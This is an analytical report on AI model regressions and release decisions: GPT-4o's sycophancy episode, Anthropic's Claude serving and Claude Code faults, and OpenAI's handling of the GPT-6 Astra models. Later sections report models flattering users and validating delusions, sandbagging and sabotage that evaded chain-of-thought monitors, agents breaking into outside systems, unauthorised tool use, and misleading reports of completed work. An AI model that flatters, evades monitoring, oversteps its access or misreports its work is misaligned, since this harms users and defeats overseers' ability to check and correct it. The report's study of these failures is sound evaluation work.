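OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also made changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement with users).

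An invented example shows how changes can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest answer: 0.9 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.7 + 0.2w

Training rewards the honest answer as long as w is below 0.4. Three changes that each add 0.15 to w would each pass if tested separately, but together they bring w to 0.45, and training then rewards flattery.

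An update to ChatGPT did well in most of OpenAI's tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many versions of the update, then ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back each day when using it. Results from OpenAI's offline tests, including tests of behaviour, were generally good too.

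The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to earn good ratings by flattering people would therefore do well in the test. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a short test could record that someone enjoyed hearing praise for a business plan, but not that they regretted it after spending money on the plan.

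People who tried the model by hand were less happy with it. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if the warning never entered the formal test results, but by the employees' account, OpenAI released the model after the team had identified the problem.

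None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI now considers the release a mistake. Whether it was unreasonable at the time depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a good update. Suppose 1 update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 14% chance of being faulty (0.03/0.22). Most such warnings would be false alarms, but 14% is still above the 10% threshold for blocking an update when releasing a faulty one does nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. OpenAI could also have spent a few days testing for what bothered the testers.

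| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches all ChatGPT users |
| Saturday and Sunday | OpenAI monitors early use while users post examples of flattery |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
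| Late on Tuesday 29 April | All users have an earlier version |

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. When one user asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI also found that the GPT-4o update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

The rollback only partly solved the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. These included GG, the late March version that OpenAI had restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. The tendency to flatter may partly predate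 GG, since OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. A comparison between HH and GG would therefore have understated how sycophantic ChatGPT had become, which is a reason to keep an older version as a second baseline.

Nobody has measured how much harm the update did. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died (Hill and Valentino-DeVries). But the reporters describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer, and the update was in use for only about five days.

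Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. Where it lacks a precise measure, it will rely on proxies or testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned volunteer trials before some launches, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. A rule that relies on judgement can catch faults nobody has a test for, but it has no threshold, so managers under pressure could overrule the testers again. The sycophancy tests are easier to check. OpenAI has since said that GPT-5 cut sycophantic answers by more than two-thirds compared with earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*.

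### Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips and serves it both directly and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. In August 2025, three faults in its serving systems overlapped.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic started sending some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. These servers were for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers inadvertently sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below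 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The second fault, the setting that put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, could also put obvious syntax errors into code. It affected the models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault came from an attempted repair. To choose each token, the serving software finds the most probable ones, spreading the calculation over many chips. Some steps ran at a higher numerical precision than others, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong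 results. This happened only for certain models and batch sizes, and the behaviour could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

### Why a fault in 0.8% of requests barely moves the average

Let q be the share of misrouted requests, s the normal success rate and s′ the success rate on the wrong servers. The average success rate is then

(1 − q) × s + q × s′ = s − q × (s − s′)

so the fault lowers it by q × (s − s′). Both success rates lie between 0 and 1, which means the difference between them is at most 1 and the drop is at most q. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average can fall by at most 0.8 points. Even that would require every request to succeed normally and every misrouted one to fail.

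Anthropic hasn't said how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose the success rate was 80% on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. The table shows how many requests a team would need to grade, before and after the fault, to have an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| What the team tests | Drop in success rate | Requests before and after (each) |
| --- | --- | --- |
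| All requests, 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 points | about 980,000 |
| All requests, 16% misrouted | 3.2 points | about 2,600 |
| Only requests to the wrong servers | 20 points | about 80 |

Comparing servers separately takes about 12,000 times fewer requests than watching the overall average, but the team first has to think of splitting the results by server. Anthropic's engineers didn't know the servers were the problem.

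The average also doesn't show how unevenly a fault can affect users. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and 800 of the 100,000 requests go to a wrong server. If requests are misrouted independently, about 550 people get at least one bad answer, and hardly anyone gets more than four. If the routing is perfectly sticky, 8 people get only bad answers and the other 992 get none. The overall success rate is the same in both cases. Anthropic's users were somewhere in between, which helps explain why some complained loudly while others saw nothing wrong.

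### How Anthropic found the three faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. These checks missed the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and correct it, so the task still counts as a success even though the user has waited longer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

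Users began complaining in early August, but at first the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and didn't stop. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the team didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

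Faults that return error messages are noticed much faster. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, and Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later. In the worst hour of the 2025 routing fault, a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests went wrong, but users got fluent answers instead of error messages.

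Anthropic reversed the setting behind the stray characters on 2 September, after eight days. It rolled back the faulty token selection for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. After noticing complaints that fitted the fault, it did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers couldn't reproduce the fault there. Anthropic started deploying the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the routing fault began. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September.

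The company then developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and planned to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also replaced the approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

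### Claude Code, March to April 2026

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Companies that called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and it avoided the rare, very long delays. A team tracking only the longest delays would therefore have seen an improvement, while one tracking only the hardest tasks would probably have seen a regression.

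A small drop in average performance can be a large drop for some users. Suppose a change doesn't affect the nine tasks in ten that are easy, but lowers the success rate on the hard ones from 60% to 40%. The average success rate falls by only 2 percentage points, but a programmer who does only hard tasks loses a third of their successes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. That may well have been true even if the users who complained were getting worse results.

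Anthropic announced the change in the program and later made the setting easier to see. Many users stayed on medium, perhaps because they were content with it or had not noticed the change. One programmer who replied to Cherny did not know about the change until output quality collapsed, and estimated having lost a day's work. Anthropic restored the high-effort default on 7 April, after 34 days, and set an even higher default for its newer model, Opus 4.7.

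The second change was also meant to help in a rare bad case. With each request, Claude Code sends the conversation so far, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches recent conversations, which makes follow-up requests cheaper and faster, but removes them from the cache after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Cherny's explanation that returning to a very long conversation after an hour could therefore use up a significant part of a customer's usage allowance. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, to make resuming them cheaper and faster.

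The program should have deleted the reasoning once, but a programming error made it do so again on every later turn of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

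The faulty code passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An automated test that runs each task from start to finish never leaves a session idle for an hour, so adding more such tasks won't reveal the fault. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

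Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code changes. The reviewer found the error when using Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when using Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic chose code it knew was faulty, and a useful reviewer must also avoid flagging sound code.

The third change was the length limit of 16 April, which included an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. After the complaints, engineers found the 3% drop by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. The drop appeared in one test, with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

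The evidence that the length limit caused a regression is weaker than the evidence that the caching fault did. A small drop in one of many tests could be due to chance. Finding it with two models makes that less likely, though both may have failed the same few tasks. The earlier tests may have been too small as well as too narrow. If the drop was 3 percentage points and a tenth of the tasks switched between pass and fail, a paired test of 200 tasks would detect it only about 27% of the time.

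Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as its customers. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It will gradually roll out changes that might make Claude less capable, after a waiting period to catch faults. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

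An engineer interviewed by LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic's explanation appeared about seven weeks after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic says it began looking into complaints in early March but couldn't at first tell them from normal variation, and that neither its tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems.

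### A customer's evidence of an earlier decline

One customer's records suggest that the trouble started before 4 March. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, filed a detailed public complaint on 2 April, according to VentureBeat. It drew on the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published the analysis, which measures how much Claude read before it changed any code:

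| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Most of the decline came before the first change on Anthropic's list. One possible cause is the arrival in February of Opus 4.6, which Claude Code began letting decide how long to think. Cherny said his team had evaluated this carefully and that it usually worked better than a fixed allowance. But in another post, after reading five transcripts from a user whose sessions were already on high effort, he reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. He said the company was investigating. This could be a fourth cause, but five transcripts can't show how many users it affected.

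The logs are also weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the team's work changed. The team ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but between five and ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 14,900 in the third. The number of files read per edit also fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, within the period classed as good in the analysis. A script that stopped Claude from giving up early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the team wrote it in response to that behaviour.

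Claude wrote the analysis from Laurenzo's data and estimated that its own reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February. Cherny replied that a new setting hid the reasoning from users without reducing it, though he accepted that the February changes could have affected its length. Rerunning a sample of the January tasks with the old and new settings would have shown whether the system had become worse or only the workload had changed.

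Other complaints fall outside Anthropic's list. InfoQ reports that Claude Code sent some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that this was visible only in detailed logs. One user claimed that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. InfoQ treats the success of that user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because it rests on one person's impression of better output, without a controlled comparison.

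### Why the tests looked good

The faults got past the tests for different reasons, and more test items would have helped with only some of them:

| Change or fault | Days until the fix or reversal | Why the tests missed it | Would more items of the same kind have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 5 | No release test measured it | No |
| Misrouted Claude requests | 30 | It affected a small share of requests | Yes, if they ran on the live servers |
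| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 | It needed an idle session | No |
| Claude Code's length limit | 4 | The set of tests was too narrow | Perhaps |
| Claude Code's lower effort | 34 | They showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | Only to measure the loss on hard tasks |

GPT-4o's sycophancy was part of the default personality that every user got, not a rare failure hidden in an average, so even a crude average score for sycophancy would probably have revealed it. Checking the worst slice of a mathematics or coding test would have made no difference. OpenAI's problem was that it didn't measure sycophancy, and that sycophancy raised the measure it trusted most, users' approval.

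The loss from misrouting was visible among requests sent to the wrong servers but barely visible in the total, so splitting the results by server would have helped more than any new kind of test. To catch the idle-session problem, a team would first have had to add idle sessions to its tests, for example by pausing some test sessions for an hour before continuing.

The lower reasoning effort differs from the other incidents because Anthropic's tests had shown that results would be slightly worse. The company judged that shorter waits were worth it, but its customers disagreed. Better statistics might have shown which tasks were most affected, though Anthropic would still have had to decide how to weigh a frozen screen against a wrong answer.

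Developers tend to add safeguards against the fault they have just had. In 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality tests on live servers, which are suited to detecting routing faults. Those tests would not have caught the lost reasoning of 2026 unless they also used Claude Code and left sessions idle. A later remedy, having staff use the public version, is more general because it can expose faults that nobody has thought to test for, though it depends on staff working the way customers do.

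### The limits of self-reported cases

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about these incidents because many customers had noticed them. The cases show that average measures can miss a regression, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require a list of all the changes the companies made, including those that caused regressions nobody reported and those that the tests correctly stopped.

The selection also favours certain users. Programmers who use Claude Code all day know what it could do last week, and many post on forums its developers read. People who use a chatbot occasionally, or who write in a language few of its engineers understand, might see an equally large drop in quality that nobody investigates. A three-day fault may also end before anyone has collected enough complaints to take it seriously.

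Even for the published cases, the size of the loss is mostly unknown. Anthropic has said how many requests went to the wrong servers but not how many failed as a result, and OpenAI hasn't released a score showing how much more sycophantic HH was than its predecessor. The evidence for each cause also varies in strength. Thai characters in an English reply leave little doubt, but OpenAI's explanation of how several training changes combined was an early assessment, made a week after the release, and doesn't separate the effect of each change.

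Both companies also have an interest in how customers see them. Anthropic says that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load, but outsiders can't verify this. The statement is also about the models, so a company could keep to it while lowering the default effort in a product. Some users suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save money. Anthropic gave speed as its main reason but also mentioned the cost to users of resuming a session, and it told Fortune that computing capacity was a constraint across the industry. Less reasoning saves both time and money, so outsiders can't tell from the dates and test results which motive mattered more.

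The testers' unease about GPT-4o looks like a clearer warning now than it was at the time because the release went badly. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt the same about updates that caused no trouble, and without that number nobody can tell how many good releases its new rule would block.

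## How developers and regulators decide to release, hold or withdraw

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. In September 2026 it shelved a much more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model overstepped its authority and gave misleading accounts of its work in internal tests. Earlier that month it had released GPT-6 Astra, although that model's hacking ability had reached the most dangerous level in the company's rules. The decisions differed because a high score at a capability threshold calls for more safeguards, whereas a bad score at a behaviour threshold stops the release.

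### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development because it could do damage before release.

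OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The managers who decide are therefore also accountable for the cost of a delay.

These thresholds concern peak capability. A drop in the score is hard to interpret because the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. If a model sandbags, OpenAI plans to use test methods that overcome this or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

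Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks an area of risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most regressions, such as excessive flattery or worse answers in Portuguese, wouldn't meet these criteria. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 version. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named found it reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service, partly because it is hard to test before release. The difficulty of testing is a good reason not to set a numerical threshold, but it doesn't reduce the harm persuasion can do.

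### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
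| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level. On that basis, it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

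It had another reason for caution. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for such cases. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. As in a non-inferiority test, whoever wants to continue has to show that it is acceptable to do so.

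The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. The company halted only part of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It worked out many of the new security requirements that summer, when Astra was already in training. A developer in this position has an incentive to choose a standard its own model can meet, so it is better to set thresholds before the results come in.

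The evidence for the Critical level came from automated benchmarks and experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. Astra also got a perfect score on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws.

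OpenAI then released Astra with several layers of protection. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks (jailbreaks), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reran the jailbreaks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing, using them as a regression suite that the model passes by refusing. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems.

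A monitor also checks the model's reasoning and actions during use and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Suppose 1 in 100,000 tasks involves a harmful action, and the monitor stops 90% of those tasks but also 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Out of 10 million tasks, it stops 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The monitor is worthwhile if one harmful action does more damage than about 111 needless interruptions, which seems likely for a cyberattack but not for a badly formatted file.

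### A regression that didn't block the release

GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

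OpenAI released Astra anyway. It pointed out that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But a model that hides more of its reasoning could receive fewer flags for the same behaviour, so the drop may overstate the improvement.

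Tests of whether Astra stayed within its assigned task also gave conflicting results. OpenAI gave both models very hard security problems and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which involved no attacks on real systems, Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

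Both results can be right, because the tests put the model in different situations. Averaging them would hide the institute's finding, which a team tracking the worst case would investigate first. OpenAI released the model together with a report on its tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The report has a section on the institute's alignment evaluation, so OpenAI had at least some outside results before the release.

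### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and to persist through obstacles. According to Origo, the model sometimes went too far, trying to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more prone to mislead users about what it had and hadn't done. Some safety measures that had improved with GPT-6 Astra got worse again.

OpenAI announced that it was postponing GPT‑6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, when a delay was especially awkward. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, as saying that the model narrowly missed the company's standard for staying within its authority and for how it reports its work. OpenAI hasn't published the standard or the model's scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

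This model's faults stopped a release, while GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability did not. One likely reason is that a developer can withhold a hacking function from most customers and still sell them the rest of the model, but it can't do the same with a tendency to misreport work, which could affect any task. Monitoring can catch some unauthorised actions, but a customer who can't trust an agent's account of its work has to check everything, so the agent saves little time.

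The hold applied only to this version. OpenAI may train later models from the same base, and it continued to release other models. For example, its *Safety* news page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: similar faults, a different decision

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was meant to handle complex professional projects better and more efficiently. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports regressions. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, which OpenAI only partly offset by adjusting what the model would refuse.

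| Model | Test result | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical level for cyberattacks | Released with restrictions |
| GPT-6 Astra | Harder to monitor | Reported and released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Overstepped its authority and misreported its work | Held back |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Less resistant to jailbreaks | Partly corrected, then released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Left out obstacles more often in its reports | Reported and released |
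| GPT-6.2 Astra | Better at evading monitoring in some tests | Reported and released |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work, then released GPT-6.2 with a regression in the same area. The fault may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2, or GPT-6.1's unauthorised actions may have been the decisive reason for holding it back. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before its rival Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on deception about obstacles, but without comparable results for GPT-6.1, nobody outside the company can tell which of these explanations is right.

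Monitoring had now become harder in two successive releases, and only a comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-5.6 Sol would show the combined loss.

GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score means developers are losing ground. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests, and that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in live use. Such tests may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions than for predicting how often either will misbehave.

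OpenAI has since made its process more formal. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs to pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. But models don't have to meet every published standard before release. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the company said current models didn't yet fully follow the document.

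### What outsiders can do

Outside assessors can check a developer's claims, but they usually can't stop a release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, data and monitoring systems. The four firms will look for misbehaviour, gaps in OpenAI's tests and weaknesses in its monitoring, and publish reports. Such access can reveal faults the developer missed. METR and Redwood Research had already found a fault that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

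The law relies mostly on disclosure and on action after release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Neither the law nor the code requires a regulator's approval before each release. In the autumn, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and California sued OpenAI over what it called a loss of control in 80 incidents. A lawsuit can make a developer more cautious about later releases, but it comes too late for people who have already been harmed.

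### Change plans for medical devices

Many medical devices need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell them, and a significant change normally requires a new application. A company that wants to retrain its software regularly could have to apply for every update, so the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan. It reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again.

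The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), asks for three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every device will get the same version.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, which covers the data, the retraining, the acceptance criteria and how users will learn about an update.
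3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

A device maker proposes acceptance criteria for each change, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough. Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding on brain scans and plans to extend it to a new type of scanner. It might promise that the updated version will find at least 90% of bleeds on the new scanner and that the share it finds on the old ones will fall by no more than 2 percentage points. An update that finds 94% on the new scanner but loses 4 points on the old ones would fail, even if its overall average had risen.

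If an update fails its criteria, the company must record the failure and not install the update. It can try again within the approved protocol. It may need a new authorisation to relax the criteria or make a change the plan doesn't cover. This prevents a team from changing the threshold after a disappointing result, which an AI developer with private standards can do unnoticed.

The approach works best for devices with a narrow purpose. The maker of the brain-scan software can list its planned changes and name the measures that matter. A chatbot's developer can't predict everything users will ask, and a new model may have abilities nobody planned. The developer could still set criteria in advance for behaviours it already tests, such as whether the model misreports its work. A plan also depends on the quality of its tests. If the test scans include few children, an update could pass and still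 miss more bleeds in children than the previous version did.

### Between full release and rollback

A developer that finds a regression can often limit the harm without withdrawing the whole update. Restricting the function that causes the harm, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities, works when most customers can do without it. A gradual rollout works when faults show quickly, but it would do little to limit the harm from a fault like Claude Code's lost reasoning, which appeared only in idle sessions.

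Adding a line to the system prompt is faster than retraining, and OpenAI did this to reduce GPT-4o's flattery while it prepared the rollback. But the tendency is still in the weights and may return in long conversations or in response to unusual requests. The new line can also cause a regression of its own, as Anthropic's limit on answer length seems to have done. A team therefore ought to test a prompt fix like any other change and remove it once the underlying fault is gone.

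Companies that use a model through an API can often pin a version by requesting a dated snapshot instead of the newest version, which lets them run their own regression tests before they switch. Pinning keeps the weights the same, but the system that serves the model can still change or fail. In 2025, serving faults at Anthropic affected models whose weights hadn't changed. Providers also retire old snapshots, so pinning only delays the decision about switching.

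Keeping the old model available lets users choose for themselves, but the cost per user rises as people leave. If the old model still needs 100 servers when its users fall from a million to 10,000, each remaining user costs 100 times as much to serve. It also helps only people who notice that the new model is worse for them and know how to switch back.

### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the menu for most ChatGPT users without warning. GPT-5 did better on most of OpenAI's tests and was less sycophantic, but many users protested. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth or its style in creative writing, and others had come to regard it as a companion. Within a day, Sam Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and it was soon back in the menu for all paying users. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much some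 of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

The protests are imperfect evidence of a regression. The system that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower versions broke down on launch day, so some people compared GPT-4o with a faulty product. The complaints also don't show how many users preferred the old model. But they revealed a loss that tests of mathematics, coding and factual accuracy couldn't have measured.

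It is hard to say how OpenAI should have responded when users missed GPT-4o. Part of what they missed may have been the flattery that the company was trying to remove, and a model that agrees with a user's delusions can do serious harm. But someone who relied on GPT-4o to edit fiction had lost a useful tool. Keeping it as an option for a while was a reasonable compromise, because it gave people time to adapt without making GPT-4o the default again.

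OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, since free users couldn't select it. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

### Why rollback gets harder with time

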